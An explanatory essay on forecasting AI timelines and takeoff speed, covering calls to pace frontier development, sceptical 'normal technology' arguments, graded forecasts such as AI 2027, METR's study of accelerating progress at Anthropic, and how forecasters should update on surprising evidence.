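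The people who want a slowdown disagree about what kind. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within 6–12 months, wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Ord would prefer a moratorium on superintelligence, which would last until society found a compelling reason to end it, whereas the word "pause" implies that development will resume automatically. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he wants laws that include speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

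One of Amodei's suggestions, according to the Axios article, is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. This could prevent a rapid move to superintelligence without stopping development. However fast its automated researchers worked, a company could complete only about four to six generations of AI a year, or 8 to 12 in two years. If superintelligence were 20 generations away, reaching it would take more than three years.

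Pacing also requires a way to measure progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan welcomes the proposal but points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have missed most of the improvement from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet.

So far, companies have slowed down very little. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, which hardly matters to a forecast for 2030. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for pacing, there were no new laws. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, arguing that start-ups couldn't afford to follow its rules as giant companies could. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the idea a "Cold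 War tactic".

Ord is more hopeful about an agreement between the United States and China. He expects leaders to take the danger more seriously once they can see it in existing AI rather than extrapolate. The size of this obstacle depends mostly on governments, because an effective international moratorium would bring the no-halt factor close to zero, a far larger effect than any delay companies have chosen so far.

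### What "AI as Normal Technology" claims

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to be slow and gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, so their reputation as the leading sceptics of rapid AI progress is only partly accurate. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to electricity and argued that its benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users that summer. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found this strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, because one disappointing model should not make anybody more sympathetic to a view that doesn't depend on capabilities advancing slowly.

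In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan divides the path from invention to impact into four stages. Researchers develop methods, such as language models; companies turn the methods into products, such as AI code editors; individuals start to use the products; and society adapts to them. Narayanan and Kapoor see speed limits at every stage.

Much of their evidence concerns the last two stages. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Courts and insurers that use software to predict people's behavior mostly rely on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The AI companies themselves adopt new AI very quickly, so slow adoption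 elsewhere would delay superintelligence only indirectly, by depriving those companies of revenue or data.

Other claims in the essay and the guide are about capability:

- In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. That is hard to maintain after METR's investigation of Anthropic.
- They argue that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect unfashionable ones, as they did with neural networks for decades. The AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen again but notes that the field is moving very fast by every available measure.
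- They think there are few real-world tasks at which AI could far surpass people. They predict, for example, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections.

If the last of these is right, AI much better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks will never exist, however fast research goes. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They accept that AI far surpasses people at games such as chess, but it has since had successes well beyond such games. Ord is impressed by AI's disproof of a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, though he adds that mathematicians also choose questions and invent concepts, which he has not yet seen AI do.

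Narayanan and Kapoor combine the two kinds of claim when they reject a fast takeoff. They don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because they think a better technical design can't remove the external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI. The obstacles to deployment are about adoption. The obstacles to building it come from the need for new scientific and social knowledge, which requires experiments on people and organisations. They think societies won't and shouldn't let AI developers scale up these experiments quickly. Like Reed's case, this part of theirs therefore depends on how much AI can learn from limited experience.

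They also expect AI to take over research gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees but says gradual growth can still be extremely fast. A takeoff with no sudden jump could easily take two years or less.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders tried to account for all the obstacles at once. They estimated the chance that, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour, which they called transformative AGI. They divided the path to it into ten steps, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, and multiplied the probabilities together.

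| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Type of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Slow progress in AI |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | Slow progress in AI |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Slow progress in AI and chips |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | Slow progress in robotics |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | Slow growth of inputs |
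| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Deliberate slowdown |
| No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | Trouble caused by AI |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Outside shock |
| No derailment by a pandemic | 90% | Outside shock |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% | Outside shock |

The final estimate is 0.4%. Failing any of the first five steps would amount to slow progress of some kind, and the chance of completing all five is 1.1%. The chance of then avoiding all five derailments is 38%. Even if nothing could derail the process, the estimate would be only 1.1%, so nearly all of the doubt in this calculation comes from slow progress.

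Part of that doubt is irrelevant to superintelligence, which needs no robots and could cost far more than $25 an hour at first. Without the steps for robots and cost, the remaining probabilities multiply to very roughly 4%. The forecast is also only for 2043, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave substantially higher odds for later dates.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that anyone who multiplies ten probabilities will almost inevitably get a low answer. Ten steps at 80% each come to 11%. Errors also compound. If the pair had overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two at every step, the correct answer would be 12%, thirty times theirs.

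Such errors are likely when steps share causes. Suppose that five steps each have a 90% chance of success if AI research turns out to be easy and 30% if it turns out to be hard, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each step then has a 60% chance on its own, and multiplying the five chances gives 8%. The true chance that all five succeed is 30%, because the successes tend to come together. A forecaster would have to multiply 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89% to get the right answer, since each success makes it more likely that research is easy. People who estimate one step at a time tend not to raise the later figures enough, because it is hard to imagine a world in which several difficult things have already happened.

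Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for this problem. Their 46% for chips and power, for instance, would have been much lower if they had not assumed success at the earlier steps. But they gave only a 16% chance that running costs would fall low enough, even after assuming that AI had the right algorithms and could learn faster than people. That seems to give little weight to the possibility that AI would help reduce its own costs.

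Some steps also have ways around them. One critic argued that better algorithms could make up for slower chips, and that AI might not need to learn faster than people. If it learned like a person but ran ten times as fast, it could get 20 years of a researcher's experience in two and then help with the other steps. In reply, one of the two forecasters accepted that AI might first become excellent at AI research and then quickly learn everything else, though he expected the need for real-world experience to be a substantial bottleneck. That route is essentially the rapid move to superintelligence, so a calculation that leaves it out is a poor guide to how likely such a move is.

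Another critic thought the 62% chance of derailment was too high, because if the first five steps were unlikely to be complete until just before 2043, little time would be left for anything to go wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that the derailments would happen earlier, while people were still developing the technology. But then multiplying by 38% amounts to assuming that a war or depression would always prevent transformative AGI by 2043, when it might only delay the technology by a few years.

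Slow progress early on lowers the probabilities of several of the ten steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted that if the algorithms arrived in 2038, only a few years would be left to train AI to do nearly every human task. There would also be less time to cut costs and build robots. Unexpectedly fast progress, like that of 2026, should raise several of the probabilities together.

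## Has AI progress been slower than expected?

AI has progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Since early 2025, progress has been slower than a few unusually bold forecasts predicted but faster than nearly all the others did. In autumn 2026, outside researchers who spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic concluded that the pace of progress there had roughly doubled, though people disagree about why.

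### Progress against *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is the best known of the bold forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its numerical predictions by how fast each quantity had grown compared with the scenario, so one that grew half as fast scored 0.5. The overall pace was about 65% of the scenario's. In July they added a note giving a pace of about 75%, based on newer data.

The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI take over coding at the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 2.3 years, until the summer of 2027. At 65%, it would take 2.7 years, until around the end of 2027. The scenario's takeoff lasts all of 2027, and at 65% it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected training compute and research staff to grow more slowly. That takeoff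 would last two years, which still counts as rapid.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category, which Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred, gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. The length of the coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at 104% of the predicted pace by one curve and 66% by another, because the graph that came with the scenario contained an error. In August the AI Futures Project raised the overall range to 70–90%, but it had also dropped the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of those was the disappointing score on SWE-bench Verified, so some of the increase may come from dropping them.

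Revenue has been much higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was then earning around $65 billion a year, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

In both gradings, AI was speeding up AI research far less than the scenario had predicted. This was partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the scenario's start, so it judged that reality had begun behind the scenario. But in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. That was only three months after the August grading, so either AI's contribution grew abruptly in 2026 or the earlier gradings had underestimated it.

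### Progress against other forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what various groups had predicted. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

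| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
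| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd made his forecasts in August 2025 for LEAP, a panel that includes experts, superforecasters and members of the public. On both tests, he expected more than most of the panel did. Three of his five formal forecasts fell within the range he gave, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may still prove too optimistic.

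He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread test scores. If scores grow by a steady multiple, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as more like a rise from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who makes this mistake will expect slow progress just before scores rise quickly.

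The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that estimate, though mathematicians could take several years to validate the result formally. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected AI to be better at solving hard problems with known answers than at having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted the progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

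Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that the medians were mostly close. Respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecasts were 13 percentage points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 88% and the result was 81%. Their worst error was underestimating the AI companies' total revenue by about half. Respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, which is much easier than forecasting ten or thirty years ahead.

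Todd notes that he and most other forecasters also correctly predicted no large changes in GDP or employment by now. Someone who judges AI progress by its economic effects could therefore reasonably say it has gone about as expected. But a takeoff would begin inside AI companies, so test results and research speed are better evidence of when it might start.

### A year of changing dates

Opinions about the pace of AI progress have fluctuated more than the pace itself. According to 80,000 Hours, short timelines became popular after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, scepticism followed in 2025, and in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion.

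Ryan Greenblatt was among those who pushed back their AGI forecasts in 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he explained that he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible, and it had not happened. He saw a reasonable counterargument, that the steady growth in the length of tasks AI could complete made it more likely that AI would automate AI research by 2033, but he thought the lack of unusually fast progress outweighed it. By his argument, even normal progress can lengthen a timeline. If some of the probability of early automation depends on a sudden acceleration, each year without one removes some of that probability.

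The AI Futures Project also moved to later dates in 2025, and then reversed direction. These are the median dates its two best-known forecasters gave for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project explained the April revision mainly by the faster growth of AI's time horizon. It had thought that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months. With METR's improved measurements and results from newer models, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also changed his judgment of how much progress is necessary. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, but he reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude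 Opus 4.6 impressed him.

In August the group added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one based on revenue. Both gave dates close to those from the time-horizon method. This agreement made Kokotajlo more confident, though he had chosen the inputs to all three methods himself. The forecasts were still very uncertain. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows that Lifland gave a 10% chance to an Automated Coder before June 2027 and a 10% chance to one after October 2070.

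The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by an international group of experts, included a similarly wide range of possibilities. It presented four OECD scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. Progress accelerated in 2026, at least at Anthropic, but it could still slow or stall before 2030.

The largest revision came in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues forecast a SAR in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR sooner than anyone else in the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. A SAR is harder to build than an Automated Coder, so Lifland's expected date for coding automation must also have become earlier, by two years or more in under three months. Several things influenced the group, most importantly METR's study of Anthropic.

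### What METR found at Anthropic

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models. It does not accept payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

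The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests into one. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

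Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do, so comparing it with them would understate its progress. Only the first explanation is a reason to think Anthropic has sped up less than METR concluded.

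Even the lowest of these estimates shows faster progress than in the earlier period, which was not slow by historical standards. That period began in spring 2024, when AI progress was accelerating across the industry. *METR Time Horizons* found that the length of task AI could complete had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The data from Anthropic show no sign so far of the slowdown it predicted.

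There are other reasons to doubt the exact figure. AI now scores close to the maximum on many of the tests, which makes further improvement harder to measure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work. The acceleration would also have been unclear from public models alone. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at those could have argued that progress jumped once, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models rule this out.

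Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of what METR found most informative, including data on algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of performance and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers go faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had some interest in appearing to make fast progress. Partway through the process, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

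METR does not seem to have found what it was hoping or expecting to find. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. METR also complained about the redactions, even though companies might give it less access in future as a result. These are reasons to trust METR's summary of the missing evidence, though they don't make up for its absence.

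METR is much less certain about what caused the acceleration, though it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not. It guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that other factors probably contributed to the first part of it in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

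METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates that they work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

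Suppose that better algorithms and larger training runs each used to add one unit of growth in effective compute a year, for a total of two. If the pace doubles, the total becomes four. METR found that growth in training compute had not sped up, so larger training runs still add one unit and algorithms must add three, three times as much as before. If algorithms had been responsible for two-thirds of the earlier growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

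Squaring this range, as in Cotra's simple model, gives a labor uplift of four to nine times. The Greenblatt formula weights labor slightly more, so the range would be about 3.5 to 7.4 times.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic has been using up the easier ideas faster for several months, and its human staff can't grow quickly enough to make up for this. AI therefore has to provide more and more uplift just to keep progress at its new pace, so Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold.

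Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many researchers would be different, because they would duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

The estimate is very sensitive to METR's main result. The table below shows the estimate for four of METR's figures, assuming that algorithms accounted for half of earlier progress, AI's help to researchers caused all of the acceleration, and ideas have not yet become harder to find.

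| Overall pace compared with before | Required pace of algorithms | Required labor uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative estimate) | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers included) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 times (highest alternative estimate) | 4.8 times | 23 times |

Doubling the pace is much harder than increasing it by 40%, because algorithms have to supply all the extra progress, which is then squared. If algorithms were responsible for more than half of earlier progress, as Kaplan's account suggests, the required uplift would be somewhat smaller. If their share were 80%, it would be 4.5 rather than 7.8 under the main estimate.

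Cotra found some support for her tenfold figure in reports by Anthropic's staff that the newest internal models made them about 12 times as fast.

### How much of the speedup came from AI?

Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings but later doubted that AI's help to researchers explains most of the acceleration. The objections concern the cause of the acceleration and do not challenge the test scores. Even if all of them are right, Anthropic could still be progressing twice as fast as before.

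The first objection is that METR ruled out training compute as an explanation, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast under the Greenblatt formula, even if AI helped researchers no more than before. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic almost certainly scaled up experiment compute faster than usual, and therefore puts AI's share below half.

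This is partly a dispute about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably attribute both the extra productivity and the extra chips to AI. But the difference matters for future progress, because AI can go on making researchers faster without new hardware, whereas running more experiments requires Anthropic to buy more chips or take them from other work.

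Tadepalli also finds the staff's reports of their own speedup implausible. The reports come from informal Slack polls in which employees chose an emoji to show how much the latest model helped them, and METR treats them as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had earlier calculated what a sevenfold speedup, smaller than the reported 12, would imply. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, rather than give up its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree to either trade.

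People can honestly overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's report in eight hours with AI, and thinks the review would have taken a full working week without AI. That would be a fivefold speedup, but for one unusual task. The wording of the question may also affect people's estimates, since someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more productive".

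Greenblatt had raised a similar doubt when Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he took this to mean that AI helped as much as if employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He thought this very unlikely.

OpenAI asked its researchers a more concrete question: what would they give up to use its newest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2? The median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. Under the Greenblatt formula, losing 30% of research compute multiplies the pace of software progress by 0.7^0.45, or about 0.85. To make up for this, labor has to become about 1.34 times as productive, since 1.34^0.55 × 0.85 is about 1. The answer about staff gives nearly the same uplift, and Tadepalli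 uses a figure of about 1.3. An uplift of this size would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

But this figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, because the researchers were not comparing the newest AI with no AI. Measurements of that earlier help are poor. METR's first experiment found that AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, begun that August, which found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. The true figure was probably higher, because many programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Multiplying 1.2 by 1.3 gives a total uplift of about 1.6. This is probably too low for Anthropic, whose staff may also use AI more heavily than OpenAI's, but it is far below 10.

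If the true uplift is near 1.6, something other than the uplift must explain most of a doubling in the pace of progress. Tadepalli's two effects, a 10–12% gain from labor and a 24% gain from extra experiment compute, together make progress about 1.4 times as fast, which matches METR's estimate when it includes all developers. The match may be a coincidence, and Tadepalli expects the true gain from labor to be higher. Still, it suggests that a dispute about the cause could affect estimates of the pace, because a doubling is a little harder to believe if the known causes add up to much less.

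Finally, Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind, whose best public model six months earlier was far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Tadepalli had stopped counting the company as a serious competitor, but by late November its new Gemini models were doing very well on tests. DeepMind's own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If the speed of a company's progress now depended mainly on its own AI, the leaders should have pulled too far ahead for DeepMind to catch up.

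Tadepalli acknowledges that DeepMind might still be behind on unreleased models, and Google has a lot of compute. DeepMind's recovery is some evidence that AI's help to researchers is not yet decisive, but it doesn't suggest that progress is slow, since DeepMind could close the gap only by improving faster than its rivals.

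## How should a forecast change when progress differs from expectation?

After METR published its findings on Anthropic, some forecasters brought their dates forward by a year or more, while others hardly changed them. People who start with different explanations of how AI progress works can react this differently to the same news without anyone making a mistake. Forecasters should give more weight to the explanation under which the news was most likely, and move their forecasts towards what it implies. If the news was equally likely under every explanation, their forecasts shouldn't change.

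### One slow year and three explanations

In an invented example, a forecaster sees a 40% chance that AI is close to automating AI research and that strong feedback will follow. The forecaster sees a 30% chance that this automation is distant but would also bring strong feedback, and a 30% chance that returns to research are weak. The chance of a year of disappointing progress is 20% if automation is near, 40% if it is distant and 60% if returns are weak.

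A forecaster might picture 1,000 possible futures. The goal is near in 400 of them, and 80 of those have a slow year. It is distant in 300, of which 120 have a slow year. Returns are weak in the other 300, of which 180 have a slow year. If the slow year happens, the forecaster can discard every future except the 380 that include one. Among those 380, the goal is near in 21% and distant in 32%, and returns are weak in 47%.

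The same calculation applies to a year of fast progress. If such a year has a 40% chance of happening when the goal is near, 20% when it is distant and 10% when returns are weak, then seeing one raises the probability that the goal is near from 40% to 64%.

| Event (all numbers invented) | If the goal is near | If the goal is distant | If returns are weak | Forecast before | After a slow year | After a fast year |
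|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid move by 2030 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Rapid move at any time | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Superintelligence at any time | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The slow year removes more than a third of the probability of a rapid move by 2030, but only about a twentieth of the probability that superintelligence ever arrives. This is because the three possibilities imply very different probabilities for 2030 but similar ones for whether superintelligence will ever exist. A second slow year would lower the three forecasts to 0.12, 0.36 and 0.78.

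The example leaves out that a slow year also uses up some of the time before 2030, which makes a rapid move by then less likely even if the goal is near. If that chance fell from 0.7 to 0.6, the first forecast would drop to 0.18 instead of 0.20.

The cause of the slow year matters too. A financial crash is about as likely whether the goal is near or distant, so a slow year caused by one would delay progress but leave the 40%, 30% and 30% unchanged. Similarly, if a single chip shortage caused two slow years in a row, the second would add little to what the forecaster learned from the first.

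Test scores are often weaker evidence than they seem, for the same reason. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than people who expected it later, but it saw no necessary connection between the two predictions. Someone who agrees with Reed that AI can master tests without mastering jobs could predict very high scores and still expect superintelligence to take decades. Neither high nor low scores should change that person's forecast much.

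### Filtering the AI Futures Model

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used the same method as the forecaster above, but with a real model instead of 1,000 imaginary futures. They left the inputs of the AI Futures Model unchanged and kept only the runs that matched their estimate that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figures lead almost directly to that number. They show progress 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives 1.7.

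In the runs that matched, the median date for a SAR was February 2027, only three months away. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the date moved later, because this ruled out the steepest runs. Most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had climbed from less than 1.2 in May and were on course to reach a SAR very soon.

Lifland and colleagues compared the result with several simpler methods:

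| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speedup gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

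The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the further acceleration that automation should bring, while most of the simpler methods just extend a trend. Another reason may be that the filter picked runs in which AI is further along than it really is. In the typical run that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR found that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of model training, which doesn't strictly contradict that run but suggests that AI is less advanced.

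The methods' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them use data from the same company. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, the speedup used to filter the runs would be below about 1.45, so the filter would select different ones.

### When the model itself looks wrong

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Filtering the model's runs can pick out those closest to what happened, but it can't add a possibility that the builders left out. When almost no runs match the outcome, a forecaster has to consider that the model is wrong.

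Suppose a forecaster began 90% sure that the model was roughly right. The chance of a 1.7-fold speedup was 4% if the model was right and, in the forecaster's view, 20% if it was wrong. The probability that the model was right and the speedup would happen was then 0.9 × 0.04, or 0.036. The probability that the model was wrong and the speedup would happen was 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. Once the speedup has happened, the probability that the model is wrong is 0.02/(0.036 + 0.02), or about 36%. More than a third of the new forecast should therefore come from something other than the filtered runs.

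The measurement could also be wrong. Suppose a study like METR's would report a speedup this large 80% of the time if the speedup were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who trusted the model completely would raise their probability that the speedup is real from 4% to only 25%, and would conclude that METR was probably mistaken. To accept METR's figure, a forecaster would have to already doubt the model or think that METR's evidence is much stronger than this.

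Lifland and colleagues accepted that their model had gone wrong somewhere. They tried different inputs and structural changes, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusions about the cause. Until someone finds the error, it is unclear whether it also affects the model's forecast of what happens after a SAR.

Only three months earlier, the group had become somewhat more confident because its three methods agreed. It had wanted alternatives to the original method because, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explained, it wasn't clear how long a task AI had to complete to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would be enough. But the methods differed only in how they set one input, the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. They shared the rest of the model, so comparing their results couldn't reveal an error there.

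Some forecasters try to allow for such errors in advance. In April 2025, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the group's model predicted, because he thought the model might be flawed or leave out something important. In January 2026, he placed the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the new model did. The surprise in November was in the opposite direction. Lifland had some reason to expect delays, since projects often run late, but an unknown error can make a model's forecast too late as easily as too early. Allowing for such errors should therefore mostly widen a forecast in both directions.

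The pseudonymous critic titotal drew a more general lesson from the 2025 model, advising people to look for plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about AI. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project replied that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely, and that a model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. The events of November give each side some support, because the model failed badly, but everyone could see how badly it failed since its builders had written down a probability.

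### The most likely year and the median

Some changes in forecasts are smaller than they appear. The Irish Examiner article *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. It contrasted 2027, when AI takes over coding in *AI 2027*, with a new forecast of the early 2030s for coding and 2034 for superintelligence. But 2027 had been the most likely year, which can be much earlier than the median.

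In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, AI Futures Project objected to several articles of this kind. The articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the new model's result when every input was set to its median. They also presented that result as Kokotajlo's view, although the inputs were Lifland's. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030. That is a substantial delay, but much smaller than the headlines implied.

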